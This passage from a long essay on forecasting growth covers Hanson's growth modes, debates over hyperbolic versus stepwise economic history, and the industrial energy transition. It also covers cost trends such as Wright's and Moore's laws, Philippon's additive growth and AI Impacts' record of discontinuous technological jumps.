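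Hanson's own example is far more extreme. He imagined a new mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, begins to affect world growth in 2041, and combines with industry as gradually as industry did with farming. In 2040 it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value, so 4% growth would become less than 4.016%. In 2041 it raises the rate by 6%, from 4% to 4.24%. Most statistical offices would have trouble telling either figure from 4%. Yet by 2047, if nothing slows the new mode, the economy grows by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040.

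### Hanson's forecasts and the test on data up to 1900

The doubling time of 2.3 weeks comes from assuming that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. In the flexible version, each new mode doubled more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Applying the past speed-ups to industry gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. These estimates are close, but they rest on only three speed-ups, one of which is the change from animal brain growth over 550 million years to human population growth. The four-mode sum gives estimates from 18 days to four years.

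The dates vary even more. If the next transition comes after as many doublings of output as an earlier human mode produced, the four-mode sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode is used, and the flexible version gives 1976 or 1996. Three of those five dates have passed without a transition. Counting each mode's doublings separately, instead of doublings of total output, moves the flexible version's dates to 2067 and 2075.

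Hanson also tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The four-mode sum then predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000. Output actually grew 37-fold. The flexible version predicts only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dates the arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of industry's doubling time is 6.4 years, compared with 6.3 using the full data. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

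The 35-fold forecast is a success for the plain sum, although Hanson chose the formula after seeing how the twentieth century turned out. The steady estimate of industry's doubling time is weaker evidence, because two fits can agree and both be wrong. They agree on about six years, but the fastest doubling of world output so far took about fifteen.

### Garfinkel's case for a step change

Hanson's fit assumes that the early figures are good enough to model. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asked whether the figures better support steady acceleration since the beginning of farming or a one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that the data give almost no reason to prefer steady acceleration.

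Part of the problem is where the numbers come from. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also fitted the equation

growth rate = c·P^b

where P is population and b is the feedback exponent. Using data up to 1700, he got a range for b of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. When he started in 10,000 BCE and added later figures one by one, b was not clearly above zero until about 1750.

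This result depends on how much weight each interval gets. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, b was clearly positive for most of the record. This was mostly due to the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which covers the first move to farming. Without that interval, b was again not clearly positive until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

A positive b for the whole record doesn't show which reading is right either. Garfinkel points out that if population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown 2% a year, the same equation would still give a positive b. A positive b shows that growth is faster at the end of the record than at the beginning, which is true under both readings. Only data from before the Industrial Revolution can show whether growth was already accelerating.

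Archaeology offers some independent data. Researchers estimate past populations of regions such as China by counting human remains, charcoal and other deposits from each period. Most of the graphs Garfinkel looked at have a short burst of growth, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, and many then level off or decline. That looks more like a step than a steady acceleration. But Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are useless for the question. Christiano, who wrote a reply, trusted them even less, because changes in how people live also affect the deposits they leave.

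Garfinkel's remaining arguments come from economic history. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people and similarly advanced technology, made little technical progress in the same period. This is surprising if population size drives invention, as in Kremer's mechanism. Garfinkel finds the historian Robert Allen's account more natural. In that account, growing trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Those machines led to further inventions, and growth that had depended on trade came to depend on technology.

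Christiano replied that a gap of a century or two between Britain and China is small in a model where chance can shift events by about 500 years. He also doubted that industry had the right kind of cause for a jump. Farming did, because the food people grow starts out tiny compared with the food they find and eventually overtakes it. For industry, Garfinkel listed seven differences from earlier societies, including energy sources, education, transport and political institutions. Seven separate causes should make the change gradual unless something makes them act together. Garfinkel answered that they may have triggered one another, as in Allen's account, but conceded that no such story is fully satisfying.

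A calculation by Christiano shows how much the evidence for early acceleration depends on the population estimate for the year 0. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth in the 10,000 years before the year 0. Four million people in 10,000 BCE would have become 52 billion, which is impossible, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, that rate gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, or 400 million people, which is much closer to plausible. Christiano accepted that errors this large could remove the evidence for acceleration between the first farmers and 1500.

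### What each model has to show

Roodman, whose model combines a hyperbola with random shocks, also replied to Garfinkel. His first objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested Kremer's finding that b equals 1, although any positive b leads to a singularity. Roodman's estimate of b for world output, 0.55, is slightly outside Garfinkel's range for population up to 1700, but much of that range is above zero.

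Roodman's other objection was that each side should write down how its errors arise, so that the data could count against its model. Any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits any data if the analyst can call every miss an error. A fit means something only if the misses look random. If a curve is too low for a whole century and then too high for the next, its shape is probably wrong, even if the average miss is small. Garfinkel accepted both objections but thought the figures were too poor for a more careful test to change his mind.

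Hanson's model has a similar weakness. He noticed that its main errors came in waves of 500 to 1,500 years, so they are not independent. Roodman (2020) writes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the model also explains little about causes. Taken literally, the plain sum implies that industry already existed two million years ago and has been growing ever since. With a doubling time of 15 years, it would have doubled more than 130,000 times, so the starting amount would be absurdly small.

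To get around this, Hanson suggested that a new mode might only become possible once the economy reaches a certain size, or that people in a larger economy might make more attempts to find one. The size of the economy would then influence when growth speeds up, as it does on a hyperbola, but the growth rate would rise in steps.

The two sides also disagree about how to count free parameters, the numbers an analyst can adjust to make a model fit. Each of Hanson's two fits has eight. A simple hyperbola has two or three, and Roodman's version with random shocks has about four. Christiano argued that a model with more free parameters should fit better even if it is wrong, and that any particular setting of eight parameters starts out less probable than any particular setting of four.

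This argument isn't enough to justify preferring the simple hyperbola. The Bayesian information criterion is a standard way to weigh a model's fit against its complexity. If the 54 data points were independent, cutting the average error from 10% to 1.8% would improve the score by roughly 185 points, while five or six extra parameters would worsen it by at most 24. The points are not independent, and many are guesses, but the gap is wide. The argument is stronger when the rival is Roodman's model, which allows history to depart from a smooth curve and so has less need to fit every bend.

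Christiano expected Roodman's model to fit the long Chinese population record better than a series of exponentials would, with fewer parameters. He also said that three exponentials fit the years since 1500, the best-measured part of history, very badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries, as industry spread from country to country, would not necessarily look like the sum of two exponentials. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the step-change view harder to test because that view no longer predicts a particular growth curve.

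Tests on later data are more informative than the fit to old data, but they don't clearly favor either kind of model. Hanson's plain sum predicted the century after 1900 well, but his flexible version did not. Roodman's model, fitted to data up to 1700, underestimated output in 1820, and Roodman accepts that growth may be best seen as episodic. A fairer test would fit both kinds of model at many past dates and score their forecasts for the following century, but only a few centuries have good enough data.

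### What people saw during the Industrial Revolution

Britain has much better records than the world as a whole, but historians have repeatedly revised their account of its growth. Estimates from the 1960s showed growth speeding up sharply in the late eighteenth century. In the early 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found a much more gradual change. Harley's index of industrial production grew about a third more slowly between 1760 and 1830 than the older figures implied. Slower growth during the industrial revolution meant that Britain must have been richer beforehand than historians had thought. More recent estimates put growth in income per person at about 0.2% a year in England from 1270 to 1700, and 0.48% a year in Britain from 1700 to 1870. Even at the faster rate, income takes more than 140 years to double.

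*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population, two of the best-measured series, to study productivity, or how much people produce from given amounts of land, labour and equipment. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because fewer workers shared the same land. Wages fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had not grown in between. Wages then began to rise above the level expected for the population, and the gap measures productivity growth.

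Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates look like steps, with no growth before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. But the extremely slow growth implied by Kremer's figures for 1200 to 1500 is also within their margin of error. The size of the later step also depends on the method, because the break around 1810 would be much larger if the estimates ignored that steam power made land less important for production. The results put the start of growth well before the famous factories, but they don't establish whether the change was a step or a slow acceleration.

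At 2% per decade, productivity rose only about 8% over a forty-year working life. Most workers' pay rose by less than that, because rapid population growth held wages down through the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The economic historian Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that an ordinary English person in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that one was under way in England.

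Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the time, did no better. They all rejected the idea of lasting rapid growth, with good reason. The supply of land was fixed, while labour and capital could increase, and land provided food, wool, timber and the charcoal for smelting iron. Growth therefore forced people to farm poorer land or work existing land harder, and returns shrank until growth stopped. Malthus argued that unchecked population grows exponentially, while food supply grows linearly at best (Wrigley 2003).

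The argument described all earlier booms well, and growth had always stopped before. It failed because coal removed the limit on energy. Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales, published by VoxEU, make it possible to follow this change over three centuries. The growth rates below are averages since the previous row, calculated from those figures:

| Decade | Coal's share of energy use | Growth of coal use per year | Growth of all energy use per year |
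|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 11% | – | – |
| 1600–09 | 19% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 1650–59 | 33% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 1700–09 | 50% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 1750–59 | 61% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1800–09 | 79% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 1850–59 | 92% | 2.8% | 2.5% |

Coal use grew about 2% a year in the time of Elizabeth I, while total energy use grew 0.5%. As coal's share rose, growth in total energy use approached coal's own rate, much as in Hanson's plain sum. The match isn't exact, because coal use itself grew faster after 1750. By then, steam engines had begun to turn heat into motion, so coal could replace muscle as well as firewood.

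Coal supplied more than 60% of the country's energy by the time Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and about 80% by Ricardo's main work in 1817. The limit that Smith and Ricardo described was already weakening. But no one at the time had these figures, which historians compiled only recently, and early coal mostly heated homes. An observer would have needed to know to measure energy. Wrigley credits Karl Marx's generation with first understanding that output was rising fast and could keep rising.

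### The warning before another transition

If history is one long acceleration, the growth rate of world output should rise for some time before a transition, so two decades of growth near 3% would be fairly good evidence against a transition in the next few years. That evidence is much weaker if history is a series of modes. In the example of the sector that doubles every year, total growth is only 3.7% five years before total growth reaches 20%, and an observer would have seen 3% at any earlier time.

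Neither reading makes another transition unlikely. Garfinkel thinks two past jumps in the growth rate should put the chance of at least one more above 50%, though the exact figure depends on prior assumptions. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, so the case for an explosion this century would be somewhat weaker. Roodman notes that if each new mode sped up growth by as much as Hanson's modes did, the transitions would come closer and closer together and still approach a singularity.

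If the economy grows in distinct modes, early signs of a new mode have to be sought in parts of the economy rather than in total output. Hanson looked for things that were already growing at the new pace before industry took over. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. His candidate for the next mode was computer hardware, whose performance had doubled every one to two years for decades. But fast-growing sectors are common, and Hanson says nearly all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them, so treating each one as a sign of a transition would almost always have been wrong.

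Christiano applies the same arithmetic to AI. If the automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about five percentage points to total growth when it makes up a tenth of output. A year or two after that, it adds about ten. He considers this plausible, though he expects automated and ordinary work to depend on each other enough that the change won't be very abrupt.

Hanson's flexible formula can be used to calculate how much that dependence matters. For an old economy growing 3% a year and a new mode that doubles every year, the new mode's weight in total growth takes about seven years to rise from 10% to 90% if the two are simply added. The rise takes less than three years if the new mode replaces the old one as sharply as farming replaced hunting, and about 70 years if the two support each other as farming and industry did. In the last case, growth statistics would give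 decades of warning.

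## Cost and performance records of individual technologies

Two changes of growth mode are too few to test a forecasting rule, but many individual technologies have yearly cost or performance figures. Researchers can fit a curve to the early figures, extend it, and measure its error on the later ones.

### Progress with time or with production

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. Each record covers 10 to 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit and compared six formulas. The two most important were:

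Moore's law: cost = B·e^(−m·t)

Wright's law: cost = B·x^(−w)

Here B, m and w are constants, t is time, and x is cumulative production, the number of units ever made. Under this general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage per year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn by doing. The other four formulas used annual production, combined two laws, or delayed the effect of production by a year.

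Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past date, then forecast the costs of later years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. For the remaining formulas, forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

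The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−m·t) and cumulative production grows as e^(g·t), eliminating t gives cost = B·x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. For example, if cost falls 10% a year while cumulative production grows 35% a year, w is about 0.35, each doubling of production cuts cost by about 22%, and both laws describe the record equally well. Their predictions differ only if the growth rate of production changes. Since cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every record, the data contain few cases that could distinguish them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds that forecasts from the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

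Computing improves much faster than most technologies, but beer and chemicals also get cheaper roughly exponentially, by a few per cent a year. The records don't support Bill Gates's claim that exponential improvement is rare and that computing had spoiled people.

### How fast forecasts go wrong

To work out how much error to expect, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend:

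y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in a random walk, so forecasts start from the latest cost. An ordinary trend line would instead have cost return to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

If someone estimates the trend from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to:

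τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from misjudging the trend. That mistake repeats every year, so the error it causes grows in proportion to τ, and the squared error in proportion to τ². In a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the misjudged trend accounts for four-fifths of the squared error. With 33 yearly changes, it accounts for a little over a third.

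Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, each using only six years of cost data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they let 63% of each shock carry over into the next year's change, the predicted errors matched the real ones at almost every horizon. They chose 63% to get this match, but used the same value for all twenty horizons.

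Their example is solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years the price had fallen about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. Putting these figures into the full formula, including the carry-over, gives:

| Year | Middle forecast, per watt | 95% range | Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.01 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19–1.28 | 14% |
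| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.29 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.18 | 5% |

Further ahead, the direction of change is more certain but the price is less certain. By 2030 a typical error is a factor of 2.8, about ten years of progress at the trend rate, so the price expected in 2030 could easily arrive a decade early or late. Farmer and Lafond found that the yearly shocks grow almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so the timing is not much easier to predict for technologies that improve faster.

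These results apply to technologies that are already improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 records and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. The price of coal has had no clear trend in 150 years. A steady fall in cost is therefore good evidence that the cost will keep falling, but the records can't show which new technologies will start to get steadily cheaper.

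Later tests give mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a Moore's law forecast fitted to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts up to 2018 fell within its stated range. The review also describes a 2021 comparison of cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made by experts and with Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Farmer and Lafond had found that forecasts more than 11 years ahead slightly overestimated the decline, so the laws don't seem to have a consistent bias. But if several technologies beat their forecasts together, their errors are not independent, and a large collection of records provides less evidence than the same number of independent records would.

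### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Most of these records cover less than forty years. Over longer periods, any one technology reaches limits. *transcending moores law* (2009) describes the standard type of transistor as following a stretched S-curve. Yet computing as a whole kept improving across several technologies. *Watching the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2007) traces the trend back from integrated circuits to vacuum tubes, relays and electromechanical machines.

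A simple example shows how this works. Suppose each technology follows a logistic curve, has ten times the ceiling of the one before, and reaches half its ceiling ten years later:

| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A (ceiling 10) | 5 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Technology B (ceiling 100) | 0.7 | 7.6 | 50 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Technology C (ceiling 1,000) | 0.05 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 76 | 500 | 924 | 993 |
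| Technology D (ceiling 10,000) | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 67 | 759 | 5,000 |
| Best available | 5 | 9.2 | 50 | 92 | 500 | 924 | 5,000 |

The best available performance grows tenfold every ten years, or about 26% a year on average, even though each individual technology levels off. The long-run curve is exponential because each decade repeats the previous one with all the numbers multiplied by ten, so on a logarithmic axis it appears as a straight line with ripples.

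The spacing of the technologies and the steps between their ceilings determine the shape of the long curve. If each gap were half as long as the last, infinitely many technologies would fit into 20 years and the long curve would be roughly hyperbolic. If the ceilings were 10, 20, 30 and 40, the long curve would be roughly linear.

In year 5, an analyst who studied only technology A would correctly conclude that it had little improvement left, but would then underestimate the best performance in year 10 by a factor of five. The useful clue is technology B, which is still worse than A but improving much faster. Theodore Modis's claim that every exponential turns out to be an S-curve can therefore be true of each product and still lead to bad forecasts for the function the products serve. However, the example assumes that a successor always arrives on time, which the earlier curves don't guarantee.

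### Information technologies whose growth rates rose

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses data that span several successive technologies in storage, from punch cards to optical disks; transmission, from single cables to optical fibre; and computation, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. For each, it tracks performance and performance per unit of cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, and each includes only the figures that set a new record.

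They fitted the family of curves dy/dt = c·y^(1+ε), which is exponential when ε is zero, and tested whether ε differed from zero. In all six series ε was clearly positive, and doubling times had shrunk. This is consistent with the exponential's success in shorter records, because a slowly rising growth rate is hard to see over a few decades. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

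Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential but could not establish which curve should replace it. Besides the hyperbola, they tried a double exponential, which has no singularity date, and a pair of exponentials with one sudden change of rate. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to be decisive. The curves nearly coincide over the recorded years and diverge widely afterwards, and the singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

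The choice of curve affects whether a change can be seen coming. If one exponential follows another, the growth rate stays constant until the break, so it gives no warning. The economist William Nordhaus, using separate data on computer speed, placed such a break around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues expected this type of curve to forecast poorly, because a model that allows one break gives no reason to rule out others.

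More recent data suggest that the acceleration did not last, at least for ordinary buyers. Rik Blok tracked the prices of computer components in *Trends in Computing* (2011) and kept collecting data until 2021, by which time the trends showed "a dramatic slowdown". Component prices are a narrower measure than world records for storage or speed, but they show that acceleration may not continue even after a century.

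### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Economists usually assume that technology in the whole economy improves exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it improves linearly. He studies total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. It is the A in:

output = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is hours worked and α is about 0.3. If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has grown by about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of 2.45% in 1947, but the same addition to a larger total is only about 1% sixty years later. On this view, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists is just what a straight line looks like in percentages.

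Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who see only the data on total factor productivity (TFP) since 1947. One fits an exponential and the other a line, and both fit well. If TFP follows the line exactly, rising from 1 in 1947 to 1.88 in 1983, it reaches 2.76 in 2019, whereas an exponential through the 1947 and 1983 values reaches 3.5. Actual TFP stayed close to the line. Across 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger with the exponential than with the line. TFP also followed a line in Taiwan, which is often described as a growth miracle.

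It takes years of data to tell exponential growth from linear growth. An exponential e^(g·t) and a line 1 + g·t differ by about (g·t)²/2. With 2% growth and a measurement error of 1%, this gap reaches twice the error only after ten years, even if the initial growth rate is known exactly. In a revised version of the paper, Philippon (2023) also simulated 5,000 economies with exponential growth to check how often chance would favour the line. The line beat the exponential by as much as it does in the US data in only about 2% of them, and in about 4% of those that happened to slow down.

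If TFP (A) grew linearly, incomes would grow faster than linearly, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, which raises output further. Output per hour grows roughly as A^1.4, so its yearly gains keep getting larger while its percentage growth falls towards zero. The claim that technology grows linearly also depends on the scale, since A^1.4 is an equally legitimate measure of technology and curves upward when A grows in a straight line.

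A more serious statistical objection from critics is that most of the linear model's apparent advantage since 1954 may come from the size of the fluctuations rather than the shape of the trend. Yearly swings in US productivity growth have shrunk since the 1950s, and a linear model with steady shocks predicts this because the same shock is a smaller percentage of a larger total. One critic calculated that the data since 1954 favour the linear model by about 50 to 1, but by only 1.6 to 1 if both models allow the swings to shrink.

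Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) partly answer this in *Is Growth Additive?*. They start with a 90% weight on an exponential and 10% on a straight line, then update the weights using ten-year forecasts of US productivity from 1890 to 2022. The weight on the line stays near 10% until the 1970s and is close to 100% by the end, even when the model lets the size of the shocks change several times. The line also does better than the exponential in 22 of the 23 countries. But the paper could not reject curves that bend upward less than an exponential, so the evidence against constant percentage growth is stronger than the evidence for an exact straight line.

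The long record does not follow a single line either. Using British income per person as a rough guide to earlier productivity, and US data after 1930, Philippon finds three breaks. The growth rates below follow from his figures:

| Period | Yearly addition (1930 level = 1) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
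| 1930–2020 | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

If this is right, percentage growth was lowest just before each acceleration, so an observer who relied on it would have been most pessimistic then. The data are rough, and Philippon placed the breaks with hindsight. The critic who examined the recent data found that exponentials with the same breaks fit the British record better than lines do. Percentage growth would then have been steady before each break instead of falling, which would still have given no warning. A commentary on The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, describes very long-run acceleration combined with recent slowing as the big puzzle of growth theory, and raises the question of why computers have not yet produced a break.

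### Exponential parts in a linear whole

Individual technologies can improve exponentially while the productivity of the whole economy grows linearly, because a cheaper component can save people only what they were spending on it. Suppose chips make up 10% of a firm's costs, their price halves every two years, and the firm needs a fixed number of them. Its total costs fall from 100 to 95 after two years, 92.5 after four and 90.3 after ten. By then the chips are 32 times cheaper, but the firm's output per dollar has risen only 11%. It can rise almost no further, because even free chips would leave costs at 90.

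The firm's productivity levels off even though the chips keep improving at the same rate. If other components then go through the same process at regular intervals, each adding a similar amount, productivity grows roughly in a straight line. Successive S-curves whose ceilings rise by equal steps add up in the same way.

If firms instead buy enough additional chips as prices fall to keep chips at 10% of spending, chips raise annual productivity growth by about 3.5 percentage points for as long as their price keeps halving. Overall productivity then grows exponentially. The effect of progress in one technology on the whole economy therefore depends on how easily people can substitute it for other things.

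Progress can also be linear because of the way people find ideas. Philippon mentions a model by the economist Charles Jones in which researchers draw ideas at random and only the best one counts. If very good ideas are exponentially rare, each doubling of the number of draws improves the best idea by the same amount, so exponential growth in research effort produces linear progress. Effort has grown, and Philippon cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes 18 times as many resources as it did in the 1970s.

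The underlying disagreement is over whether ideas multiply or only add. Economists often defend exponential growth with examples such as the microscope, which made later medical discoveries possible. Philippon replies that this chain ends unless the medical discoveries also help people build better microscopes. He finds it implausible that getting electricity earlier would matter as much today as exponential growth implies. By his calculation, if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years sooner, US output today would be about twice as high under exponential growth but only about 15% higher under linear growth. He accepts that computer chips may come close to a true feedback loop, since chips help design better chips. He considers such a loop almost impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution".

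## How often technologies jump off their trend

Explosives improved slowly for more than a thousand years, from the invention of gunpowder to 1944. The best explosive in 1945 was more than two thousand times as powerful as the best one a year earlier. The costs of solar panels and chips mostly change in small yearly steps, so extrapolating them works tolerably well unless a similar jump occurs. How far a forecaster should trust a smooth record therefore depends partly on how often technologies make such jumps.

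The fullest count comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a project led by Katja Grace that ran until 2020.

### Measuring a jump in years

Bridges and superconductors have no common unit, so the project converts every advance into years of progress at the previous rate:

jump = (gain over the last record ÷ previous gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead. A record that stays flat for a century and then returns to its trend doesn't count as a jump, because the elapsed years are subtracted. The project counts jumps of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years large.

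The hard part is deciding what the previous rate was. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers averaged progress between two chosen records instead of fitting a line through all of them. They treated the past as linear unless it curved upward, and leaned towards an exponential in doubtful cases. They kept the old trend after one surprising record and switched to a faster one only after two in a row.

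The altitude record shows how much the size of a jump depends on the trend chosen for comparison. In December 1783 a hydrogen balloon rose to 2,700 metres. By 1914 a German naval gun could fire a shell to about 17,000 metres, and in 1918 the Paris Gun reached 42,300 metres. Between 1783 and 1914 the record rose by an average of about 110 metres a year. The Paris Gun added about 25,300 metres in four years. At the earlier average rate, that gain would have taken 231 years, so the gun was 227 years ahead of the linear trend. But the two earlier records fit exponential growth of 1.4% a year equally well. At that rate the same gain would have taken 65 years, so the gun was only 61 years early. AI Impacts gave the exponential trend a weight of 48% and reported the linear figure.

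Missing data could also create a false jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) states that its list of guns may be incomplete. But even if shells had climbed steadily higher over those four years, each year would have brought more than fifty years of progress beyond the linear trend.

Nuclear weapons were far ahead of the previous trend in explosive power whether that trend is treated as exponential or linear, but the size of the jump depends on which is used. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by their power per kilogram, with TNT rated at 1. Gunpowder was rated at about 0.5 around the year 800, the best explosive of 1942 at 1.85, and the Nagasaki bomb of 1945 at about 4,500. Before the bomb, power had doubled roughly once every 600 years. On that exponential trend, the bomb's eleven doublings amounted to about 6,800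 years of progress. On a linear trend, the bomb was 3.8 million years ahead.

### What the search found

The project's 21 case studies covered 38 trends. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a century. In total, 63 separate events produced 88 jumps.

Many of these say little, because the earlier trend was too short or too noisy to support a forecast. A researcher therefore judged which jumps clearly broke an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those robust. Ten events passed this test with a jump of more than a century, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them. The table measures all ten against both a linear and an exponential past, using the project's data:

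| Event | Record before and after | Years ahead of a line | Years ahead of an exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures: 13 to 62.5 m | 36,000 | 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship tonnage: 3,900 to 23,000 | 1,800 | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message: 14 to 455 knots | 2,100 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message: 455 to 35,000 knots | 1,300 | 12 |
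| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude: 17,000 to 42,300 m | 227 | 61 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing: 26 to 106 knots | 351 | 101 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span: 564 to 1,067 m | 132 | 54 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Power per kg (TNT = 1): 1.85 to 4,500 | 3.8 million | 6,800 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic: 288 to 10,000 knots | 524 | 28 |
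| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature: 35 to 93 K | 140 | 33 |

AI Impacts measured the pyramid, the Great Eastern and the bomb against an exponential trend, and the other seven against a linear one. If all ten past trends were exponential, only five events would be more than a century ahead of trend, with the transatlantic flight barely past that mark. The other five would still be 12 to 61 years ahead. Grace expected correcting errors in the data to add or remove no more than three events, so the choice of trend matters more than the errors.

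Ship sizes fit a hyperbola better than either a line or an exponential. The largest warships of the Royal Navy account for 19 of the 88 jumps, and all 19 disappear if their past growth was hyperbolic. Someone who assumes milder growth can therefore mistake a steepening trend for a series of jumps. The Great Eastern, a passenger ship that the project compares with those warships, is about 400 years ahead of the milder trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. It could hardly have been further ahead of the hyperbola, because the fitted singularity date was in the late 1860s and nothing can be ahead of a hyperbolic trend by more than the time left until its singularity. In the worked index with six years to go, even a leap from 17 to a million would count as slightly less than six years.

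Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not put American syphilis deaths as much as ten years ahead of their trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Particle accelerators and telecommunications improved smoothly.

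### What the ten events have in common

Four of the ten are Atlantic crossings, where smooth improvement in one quantity doesn't appear in the record until another passes a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross without stopping, and planes didn't have that range until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so more than a decade of gains in speed entered the record at once.

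The first missile to cross the Atlantic was bound to beat the speed record for crossings by an enormous margin, however gradually rockets improved. A missile's engine runs only at the start, so it coasts most of the way, and Grace estimates that coasting across the Atlantic takes a speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest plane to have crossed by then had averaged 288 knots.

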